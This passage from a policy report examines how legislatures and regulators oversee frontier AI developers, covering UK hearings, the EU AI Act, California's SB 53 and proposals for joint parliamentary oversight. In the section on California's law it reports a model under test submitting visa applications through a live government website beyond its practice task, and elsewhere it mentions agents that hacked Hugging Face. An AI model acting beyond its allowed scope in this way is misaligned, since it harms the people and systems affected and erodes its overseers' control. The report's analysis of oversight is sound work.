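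The committee also found that British law does not provide for independent checks on developers' safety claims or sufficiently control how developers train models and use them before release. It found whistleblower protection inadequate too, which affects Parliament directly because former employees supplied much of the striking evidence in October.

The committee recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had said two months earlier that large developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that used their systems. Those businesses are often less powerful and less able to identify the risks.

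In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models. Rough noted that the government had not introduced such a law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

There is a case for caution about making tests compulsory. Cooperation has given AISI access and expertise that a new regulator might take years to acquire, and a company forced to take tests could become less forthcoming about everything else. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew, while keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China. Firms in those two countries build most of the leading models. A developer that disliked a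 British testing law could delay its product in Britain, much as Meta withdrew news from its platforms in Canada.

But voluntary access has failed before. In 2024 another Commons committee reported that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at a summit in November 2023. Rowe's *MPs on AI* says the MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

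### What MPs can check

AISI's findings do not automatically reach Parliament. In January 2026 an MP asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

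An MP asked whether ministers had discussed with their American counterparts Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The government's December reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), did not say whether the pause had come up, but it described regular contact with Washington on AI and said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

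Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of tests could reveal unreleased products and discourage companies from offering access. But secrecy also makes it hard for MPs to tell whether a company has refused access. MPs have also faced delays in meeting AISI. The committee, under its earlier name, asked in July for a meeting and got no confirmation for almost two months, according to its letter to the institute's director (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

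A dispute with Anthropic in November and December tested the committee's access more directly. Anthropic had given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, internal data and documents for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

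The public version of METR's report was redacted, so Byrne wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text and the reasons for the redactions. Anthropic replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

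Byrne (2026) answered the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. He also said the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

That criticism is only partly fair. If fast progress is dangerous, information that would help rivals move faster is a safety risk as well as a trade secret. Anthropic could also point to the Commons committee that published Facebook's sealed emails in 2018. But Anthropic had already let METR, an outside body it chose, read the confidential material. Its objection to a private reading by elected members needs a better explanation than the one in its letter.

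The committee could respond with a formal order. Anthropic has staff in Britain, as Facebook did, but the unredacted report may be held only in California, and the Commons has few ways to punish a refusal. Embarrassing the company may work better, since it has publicly called for AI companies to accept more scrutiny.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada's dispute with OpenAI concerned an 18-year-old ChatGPT user who killed eight people, most of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm, and contacted the police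 only after the shooting.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa, where they met him and other ministers on 24 February. He said afterwards he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Two days later the company promised to refer more cases to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian officers and get better at detecting banned users who returned. The attacker had opened a second account after the first was banned, and OpenAI said it would have reported the first under its new criteria.

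Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Solomon and the premier of British Columbia in March and apologised to the town in a letter the following month. Canadian parliamentarians never got as much from Mark Zuckerberg. The deaths of children had angered the public more than a hearing on data policy could, and ministers could credibly threaten a new law.

The promises were valuable but hard to check. A company can change its threshold for reporting users to the police, and outsiders cannot see the cases that fall just below it. Lowering the threshold also carries risks, because people tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, and a mistaken report could bring armed police to someone who needed a doctor. A legislature is better placed than a company to balance these risks, but it would need figures on flagged accounts and police referrals to do so well.

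### What the EU can require

The European Union has gone further than Britain in turning such requests into legal duties. Its AI Act covers providers, including those based abroad, of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, so it cannot leave regulators without a contact, as X did in Brazil.

Since 2 August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the regulator, have a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers must also test and secure models with "systemic risk", reduce serious risks from them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

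The Commission could enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act set out its main powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documentation and other information from the provider | When it needs to assess compliance |
| Evaluate a model | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
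| Request measures | Tell a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk needs serious concern based on an evaluation |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For an intentional or negligent breach, including misleading answers or refused access |

The European Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for refusing access to a model. Britain's AISI cannot fine companies for the same refusal. However, providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules.

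The 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, mainly postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment. They did not change the August 2026 start date for enforcement against model providers. They also gave the AI Office responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the Office should usually supervise both a model and the company's chatbot built on it, rather than leaving the chatbot to a national regulator.

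The European Parliament helped write these powers but cannot use them. Its members can question the Commission about a developer, but the Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they obtain. An MEP who wanted to read a company's safety tests could therefore face much the same obstacle as Byrne, although in the EU a public authority would at least have the right to see them.

The Parliament also depends on the Commission to propose legislation. In a debate on 22 October, MEPs pressed the Commission over its withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, which was meant to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant to agree to it, as Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said a fine could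 punish a company without compensating anyone it had harmed. Other MEPs were more worried that further rules would hold back European developers.

### California's law and the federal response

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has its own law on frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

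These larger developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It addresses several of the gaps the British committee identified, but it does not let the state test a model or stop its release.

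In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the emergency office within 15 days, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State officials may pass these reports to the legislature after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Legislators may therefore see confidential information through a route that British MPs don't have. However, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

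California's law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live US State Department website. The model's task was to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. No one processed the applications, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The law would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt, although legislators might want to know about such an early warning.

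Anthropic itself told the federal government about the applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but these were voluntary. At the end of November, there was still only a proposal to give the US government power to temporarily halt the development of advanced AI.

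Congress can subpoena the American developers. Jim Jordan's inquiry covers OpenAI and xAI, but it is about foreign influence on American speech, and members would not learn from it whether a new model was safe.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. A foreign legislative committee can already read the frameworks and model reports that the law requires companies to publish, and ask company witnesses about any differences between those documents and their testimony.

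### How this compares with the platform hearings

AI developers have been more willing to attend hearings than Facebook was, but they send people with jobs similar to those of the people Facebook sent to the IGC. Three of the four witnesses listed for the British hearing before Byrne's committee had "policy" in their titles. A policy executive can explain a company's position on a bill, but may know little about how an unreleased model behaved in a particular test.

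Facebook also told the IGC that it welcomed regulation, but Anthropic's proposals go further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and later set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, responded to the September call by saying that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post".

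Geese has a point, since Anthropic described its own steps towards those principles as voluntary and, in the same letter, refused to give Byrne the full report on a closely related subject. But it is easier to hold a company to a specific proposal than to general support for regulation. A committee could ask each of the four developers whether it would accept a legal limit on self-improving AI, who should measure the speed, and what records an inspector could see.

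AI developers' answers are harder to check than those of social media platforms were. Users, journalists and researchers could see much of what Facebook and YouTube carried. An AI model's most worrying behaviour may happen during training or internal use, before any outsider has access to the model. MPs then have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose, on former employees whose knowledge is going out of date, or on testers who may have promised to keep the details confidential.

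## What joint bodies do parliaments have for AI, and what can they do?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) has 184 member parliaments, but there seems to be no public record of it questioning an AI developer as a witness or obtaining an internal document from one. The same is true of the smaller groups in which parliamentarians from different countries discuss AI. By contrast, a British committee questioned four AI developers in October 2026. That committee has 11 members, according to the list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report.

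These bodies mostly adopt recommendations, publish guides, train MPs and staff, and speak for parliaments at UN meetings. Some of this work could help national committees ask developers better questions, though it is hard to tell how much parliaments use it.

### The IPU's texts on AI

The IPU dates from 1889 and has a permanent secretariat, which the IGC never had. Its members and partners have produced three main texts on AI since 2024, not counting a resolution on autonomous weapons.

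| Text | Who adopted it | What it asks of AI companies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, 17 October 2024 | The IPU Assembly in Geneva, unanimously | To disclose how they use data and how their AI makes decisions, under standards still to be written | None |
| Kuala Lumpur Declaration, 30 November 2025 | More than 200 MPs and parliamentary staff from 65 countries | To agree quickly with governments on safety measures and "red lines" | Progress updates from parliaments by 1 June 2026 |
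| Istanbul motion, 18 April 2026 | One of the IPU's standing committees | Nothing specific | None |

More than 650 parliamentarians from 135 parliaments attended the 2024 Assembly, according to the Canadian Group of the IPU (2024). Two MPs, Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania, presented the resolution. Delegates approved its 25 points, set out in the IPU's *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024). Most were requests for parliaments to take steps such as checking existing laws for loopholes and acting against deepfake intimate images. The delegates were also "alarmed" that large technology companies had lobbied for rules that might mainly benefit the companies.

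The resolution does not mention testing models before release or reporting serious incidents, two of the main subjects the British committee later asked developers about. An MP can quote it in support of a bill at home, but it does not bind any parliament, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

The Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025 was more ambitious. Malaysia's parliament organised it with the IPU, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). In the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), the participants rejected the "concentration of power in the hands of a few actors" and called for red lines that AI must not cross. They left governments, companies and others to decide what those lines should be.

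Their 13 recommendations were mostly about what each parliament should do at home. One of the most useful for oversight was to create or strengthen parliamentary bodies with a mandate to scrutinise how companies and others develop and use AI. Several others dealt with parliaments' own use of AI. The most concrete joint project was a shared AI system to help MPs and their staff with tasks such as drafting laws, scrutiny and constituents' cases. Nobody proposed a joint hearing, although one recommendation encouraged parliaments to explore "new opportunities for international forums".

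The participants wanted every parliament to send a progress update by 1 June 2026 and asked the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. As of early December, neither a status report nor a count of the parliaments that replied appears to be public. Six weeks before the June deadline, the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights had asked parliaments to "take steps to implement" the recommendations, but its motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), did not repeat the deadline.

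The IPU already collects information from parliaments. Its 2026 World e-Parliament Report, on parliaments' use of digital technology, draws on data from 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries, according to the IPU's page on AI. Some delegations also followed up on the Kuala Lumpur conference without waiting for a status report. Kenya's delegation wrote an account of the conference that includes its own recommendations, and the Parliament of Kenya keeps the account in its library.

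The closest thing to a public progress report is the IPU's list of what parliaments are doing about AI. The list covered 57 countries at the time of the Kuala Lumpur conference and 68 by 25 May 2026, according to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* and *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), respectively.

The increase does not show that the declaration worked, because the IPU counts many kinds of activity. The list includes Chile, whose Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to regulate AI in October 2025, and Burkina Faso, whose transitional assembly held a debate in which members asked a minister about the use of AI. Some entries are out of date. Canada's still describes Bill C-27 as under discussion, although the bill died in January 2025. The list is a good starting point for an MP looking for foreign laws to borrow from, but the MP would need to check each entry.

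### The webinar on extreme risks

In 2026 the IPU held a webinar for parliamentarians on AI uses and capabilities that some scientists and politicians consider too dangerous to allow. The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI* lists four concerns: offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the control of nuclear weapons; help for non-experts who want to make biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

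Milton Dick, the speaker of Australia's House of Representatives, opened the webinar as the IPU's president. He had taken part in the IGC's Dublin session in 2019, where he was wary of one set of rules for every country. The speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who was co-sponsoring a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI; Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act; and the Canadian MP Greg McLean. A Romanian MP, a former Costa Rican legislator and two specialists from outside parliament also spoke.

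The IPU intended its webinar partly for the AI industry, but no company was on the list of speakers, so a developer could watch legislators discuss its products without having to respond. The webinar lasted only 90 minutes, or about 11 minutes for each of the eight speakers.

Trahan's presence was valuable because the US Congress stopped taking part in the IPU in the late 1990s and is not a member. The IPU can therefore pass a unanimous resolution on AI without a vote from the legislature that can most easily compel OpenAI's or Anthropic's executives to testify. Trahan could share what she knew but had no power to commit Congress.

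An online event has some advantages over the IGC's hearings. MPs from New Zealand wanted to attend the Ottawa session but could not afford the trip, while anyone with an internet connection could follow the webinar in English, French, Spanish or Arabic.

The IPU also published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*. According to its summary, the brief offers practical steps that lawmakers can take to strengthen democratic accountability and international cooperation and to support public safety. The brief can help a committee decide what to ask for, but it gives the committee no new right to information from a company.

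### The OECD group and regional bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has a Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence. The OECD calls it the first international network of legislators dedicated to AI policy. The group has no power to call witnesses, but members of parliament and parliamentary officials use it to compare laws and draw on the OECD's work on AI. This could be especially useful to an MP whose parliament has few researchers.

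The OECD created the group in 2020 and re-established it in 2026, so it had presumably lapsed in between. This suggests that even a permanent organisation can stop working on a subject.

Regional bodies have taken up AI as well. In October 2024 the parliamentary assembly of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a resolution, sponsored by the Philippines, on working together on AI (AIPA's *Encouragement in Strengthening Collaboration Among ASEAN Member States on Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). In June 2025 parliamentarians from the BRICS group of emerging economies met in Brazil and called for laws on the transparent and ethical use of AI. Cyprus's parliament hosted a conference on AI in January 2026, during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Participants included parliamentarians, academics and representatives of EU institutions.

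Legislators with more direct influence over developers have also worked together, but within one country. On 3 September 2026, sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in several US states published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the US, and a state law can bind them directly, as California's already does.

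### What parliaments say they lack

Parliaments' requests help explain the bodies' interest in training. At a UN summit on AI in Geneva in July 2026, speakers on an IPU panel said that many parliaments, especially in poorer countries, needed better technical advice and research support, according to the IPU (2026). They asked international organisations to help.

Zambia's National Assembly surveyed all its MPs and staff before it began training them on AI. The survey found uneven knowledge of AI and "significant gaps" in awareness of how to govern it, according to an IPU account. Other parliaments probably have similar gaps, though few have measured them.

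On 7 October 2026 UNDP published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note on what worries parliaments about AI, how they have begun to respond and what support they need. It uses evidence that UNDP and its partners gathered. In the earlier *Harnessing AI for Human Development requires future-proofed parliaments*, UNDP recommended specialist MPs and staff, dedicated committees, and independent audit bodies that report to parliament. UNDP's *Empowering parliaments to shape our digital future*, also published earlier, proposed a parliamentary network on AI governance and said that AI safety institutes could help keep MPs up to date.

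Briefings from the institutes would probably help most, because their staff have tested unreleased models and most parliamentary researchers have not. But an institute that relies on developers' goodwill may be reluctant to tell MPs much.

Lack of expertise also limits what a parliament could do with stronger powers. If a developer handed over a long technical report, a committee without qualified staff might miss the important parts or depend on the company to explain them. This is a good argument for training, but a weaker one for delaying hearings until it is complete, since a company's former employees can help a committee question it, as they did in Britain.

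### What governments arrange among themselves

Heads of government have had more success than the IGC in getting chief executives to a meeting. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks on AI safety in Paris, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei joined by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg turned down a video link with members of eight parliaments. However, the executives at the Paris talks joined a discussion with around 50 people, which is much easier than answering a committee's questions as a witness.

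Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised testing by outsiders and mechanisms for shutting models down. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US treasury secretary took part in the talks.

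CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories had not set shared limits on risk. Governments had already taken on that task in May 2024, when 27 of them and the EU committed to finding common thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

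Some of the countries that signed in Paris had asked for more seven weeks earlier. In a joint statement published by the Dutch government on 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before a model's release and for qualified outside experts to have enough access to assess the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories also wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They suggested that UN member states consider a new international body to set standards, check compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds.

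Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands backed both texts. In September they wanted compulsory testing, and in November they signed a declaration that relied on companies' promises. The two positions are compatible, since promises can be useful while a law is being prepared, but a government can also use them as a reason to postpone the law.

The September statement has a larger gap because the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, which include the home governments of most leading developers, did not sign it. The United States and China did both sign a statement at a summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, in which 86 countries called for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. But that statement contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

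The September signatories addressed their requests to companies, governments, regional bodies and UN member states, but not to parliaments, although most governments would need legislation to make testing compulsory. MPs in the 21 countries can still use the statement. An Australian or Canadian committee can question the prime minister who signed it about when a bill will follow, and ask a developer whether it would accept one.

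Governments also cooperate through the institutes they set up to test AI. In April 2024 the American and British institutes signed the first formal partnership between such bodies. They pledged to share data for evaluating models and to run joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Singapore and Canada later made their own arrangements with Britain, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and Britain and Germany have issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security. An international network of institutes, with members from nine countries and the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

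The institutes can examine a model and compare results with colleagues abroad, which none of the parliamentary bodies can do. But when two institutes share a confidential finding, their governments may learn about a problem without their parliaments knowing. The IPU has no access to this exchange. In 2024 its members asked it to find ways of contributing to international talks on AI, and by July 2026 it was co-hosting a side event at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

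### Why the standing bodies have not questioned a developer

The IPU cannot summon a company, but it could invite one, and its 2024 resolution recommended new kinds of discussion with the private sector. A developer might well accept, since four came to the House of Commons without a summons.

The IPU's size is probably one obstacle. Its members range from the parliaments of long-established democracies to China's National People's Congress, and they would have to agree on who should ask the questions and what to ask. Rogier Huizenga of the IPU gave the IGC a similar warning in 2019, when he suggested starting with like-minded parliaments. The smaller OECD group has less of this problem, but its stated purpose is to let legislators learn from one another.

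An MP from a country with no AI law may get more from a colleague who has drafted one than from meeting a company's head of policy. The IPU is better for this kind of exchange than the IGC was, because it reaches far more countries and its work does not end when a few founders lose their seats or change jobs.

Because a national committee hosted them, the IGC's hearings produced evidence that a resolution could not have, such as Richard Allan's admission about private data. The Canadian committee that hosted the Ottawa session has been studying the regulation of AI since the second half of 2025. According to the IPU's list, academics, non-profit organisations, officials and the AI minister appeared before the committee in February 2026. The list includes no members of other parliaments.

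## How could legislatures oversee frontier AI developers together?

The IGC questioned only American companies, whereas most of the leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China. IGC members could also see much of what the companies did by opening an app, but legislators can see less of what AI developers do. Ministers and legislators have made several proposals for overseeing AI jointly, mostly through bodies that governments would run. Parliaments could borrow from these proposals and from what worked in overseeing platforms.

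### How AI developers differ from platforms

Coordination should be easier because legislatures have few companies to question. The British business committee heard from four major developers at one session. But this concentration also leaves most countries with little influence over the industry. Dutch MPs put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 80% and Europe's at about 5%. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, says these figures come from 2025 research by the group Epoch AI.

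The MPs were asking about 12 June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American decision on export controls. Aerdts confirmed that all users had lost access and that the Dutch government had received no warning. The restrictions have since ended. The usual worry with platforms was that a firm would choose to leave a country, but this service was cut off because of a decision by the firm's own government, and no foreign legislature had any say in it.

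AI can also do damage before anyone outside the company can use it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. If a committee waits for public evidence, as committees could with Facebook, it may not act until the damage is done.

The records of such an event are logs, test results and descriptions of what a model can do. Few MPs can interpret them without help, and some would be useful to a rival or an attacker. Even a new law could leave much hidden. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they deployed a model confidentially for security reasons, they could postpone publishing the report on it.

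Some developers let anyone download their models, and they cannot recall those copies the way Facebook could delete a post from its own servers. Aerdts wrote that freely available models come close to the most advanced ones, and that much of what an AI system can do comes from the software around the model. A committee can still ask the developer how it tested the model before release. To deal with later misuse, legislatures would also need rules for the companies that run or modify such models.

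### A new joint hearing

The easiest way to repeat the IGC would be for the British committee to invite foreign members to join its inquiry, which has no end date. London is a better venue than it was for Facebook, because a summons there could reach Google DeepMind's chief executive. Canada may soon have a committee that could host too. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported interest from several parties in a permanent committee on AI.

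A joint hearing on frontier AI would have only the host legislature's powers, as in 2018. Richard Allan's admission about private data that year shows that such a hearing can produce evidence. But the host could do little about Mark Zuckerberg's absence because he was in California, and it would have the same difficulty with the top executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are also based there.

A developer could also copy Facebook by accepting the invitation but sending someone from the policy department, who would promise to write later with the details. Members could make this harder by asking for the person responsible for a particular decision or task, such as approving a model's release or running its safety tests. If the company sent someone else, the members could begin by establishing what that person did not know.

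Secrecy would be a bigger problem than it was for the IGC, whose hearings were public, because some evidence about AI models would need a closed session. When the IGC met in London, its foreign members were formally witnesses. If a visiting member leaked a document after returning home, the host parliament would have no practical way to punish them. Each visitor's own parliament would probably have to promise in advance to enforce the host's secrecy rules. No published proposal seems to deal with this.

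### Separate hearings with shared questions

Committees can also cooperate without meeting. Before its October session, the British committee published some of the questions it might ask, according to UK Parliament. They included what stops competition between companies or countries from causing a race to the bottom on safety, and which international requirements should be mandatory. Other committees could ask the same companies these questions and share the transcripts.

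Legislatures have plenty of opportunities to coordinate their questions. The hearings that Google and Meta attended in India, Ireland and Britain in 2026 covered different subjects, but each could have included a few common questions.

Committees would have to ask narrow questions, because every developer will say that it takes safety seriously. They could ask how many serious incidents a developer recorded in the past year and which governments it told, then compare the answers. A developer that reported seven incidents to legislators in London and four to legislators in Ottawa would have to explain the difference.

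The investigation of 23andMe suggests that joint oversight could work, since a joint letter from two regulators revealed that the company had told them different things. But those regulators could demand answers, whereas Facebook left many of the British committee's questions unanswered in 2018. A second committee asking the same questions might not have got answers either.

Each committee would use its own powers, so the arrangement needs no treaty and could continue if an election removed one of the members. Two clerks could start it by email. A developer's simplest defence would be to prepare one vague answer and give it to every committee. The developer could also decline invitations from countries where it has little to lose, although a committee that did get a witness could then ask questions on behalf of those countries.

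### Matching laws and information gateways

If several countries passed matching laws, a developer would have to test its models and report incidents on similar terms in each. Information gateways would then let the regulators compare what they received.

The American states of California, New York and Illinois already have similar laws on frontier AI, though their legislators did not work from a common text. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found an earlier federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan "remarkably similar" in scope to the three states' rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers.

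Small differences between California's law and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, could decide whether an incident must be reported. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and counts loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill would allow 72 hours and has no such condition, so a developer that lost control of a model without anyone being hurt would have to report it only under the federal bill. Both set a maximum penalty of $1 million, but the federal bill treats each day as a new violation, so reporting 30 days late could cost $30 million.

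The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January.

Imposing matching duties on developers does not by itself let regulators in different countries share evidence. Canada's privacy act offers a template for allowing such sharing, which it limits to similar foreign bodies, under a written agreement and for a limited purpose. Within the United States, the FRONTIER Act takes a simpler approach that would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) mentions no foreign recipients. Congress could extend the opt-in to foreign regulators that promise the same confidentiality, though nobody appears to have proposed this.

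A gateway also needs a body to receive the information, and Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. Parliament's human rights committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to check whether a pending cyber security bill would cover some of the problems it has heard about, including incident reporting.

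Britain and Canada could investigate 23andMe together because their privacy laws were similar enough to apply to one set of facts. When Grok made sexualised images, however, regulators opened separate cases under different laws, and X could vary what Grok did by country. Matching laws would give AI developers less room to vary their products in this way. A developer would also lose more by withdrawing from a market, because it would have to leave several countries to escape one rule.

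A developer could still interpret "incident" narrowly, or withhold documents as legally privileged, as 23andMe did. Regulators might not find out, because they would depend largely on what the developer chose to report. Campaigners made a similar complaint about the EU's AI Act in an open letter to European leaders, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

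Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that technology firms would welcome greater harmonisation of rules. Harmonised rules could be either strict or weak. The FRONTIER Act would harmonise American law partly by forbidding states to impose new duties on catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the earlier draft would have restricted the states for three years.

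### Relying on the home legislature

The US Congress could obtain documents that no other legislature can reach. A Canadian chair could ask an American colleague to include a question in a subpoena, and read the answer when Congress published it. Such cooperation may become politically easier now that Democrats have won both chambers in the November elections. Uuk reports that Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, sees an opening to talk to Congress about international AI rules but does not expect quick results.

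The subpoena power would remain entirely American. A congressional subpoena must serve Congress's own legislative purpose, so a company could challenge one that a committee issued purely as a favour to Canadian legislators. Some incidents will interest both sides, but the American chair would decide which incidents those are.

Legislatures' experience with online platforms gives them little reason to depend on help from the US Congress. David Cicilline took part in the International Grand Committee in 2019 while his subcommittee was investigating Facebook, but six years later Jim Jordan used the parent committee's subpoenas to investigate foreign regulators. A developer that wanted to avoid helping foreign legislatures could lobby the majority in Congress or wait for the next election. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, experts and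 policymakers privately fear that the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. Some of them want a group of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to set its own rules.

Congress might also lack the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would receive a copy of any emergency order suspending a model, but for incidents it would get only an annual report with anonymised and combined information. A committee that wanted details would have to subpoena the developer or the Commerce Department.

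Other legislatures could do the same on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind is based in Britain and Mistral in France. A British committee could question DeepMind's managers on behalf of colleagues abroad, and could offer to do so in return for an American chair's help. China's National People's Congress could not realistically do the same with Chinese developers, because it does not conduct independent inquiries into companies.

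### A permanent secretariat

The IGC ended after its founders moved on, and nobody was responsible for following up on witnesses' promises. A secretariat could keep a record of questions and answers between hearings and employ people who understand safety tests. If ten parliaments each paid for one specialist, they would share a team that few could afford alone.

The secretariat would have no power over companies, so national committees would have to obtain the evidence and appoint the secretariat's staff as advisers, bound by each committee's secrecy rules. This arrangement is an inference from how committees already use outside specialists, because the published proposals are for somewhat different bodies.

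The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) could host joint oversight. According to its April 2026 motion, its members had already given parliaments and the IPU "a comprehensive mandate" to act on AI (Inter-Parliamentary Union, 2026). But its membership may be too varied to agree on sharing confidential evidence, and the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* reports that most parliaments are still deciding how to organise their work on AI. A smaller group of parliaments with active inquiries would be quicker to set up.

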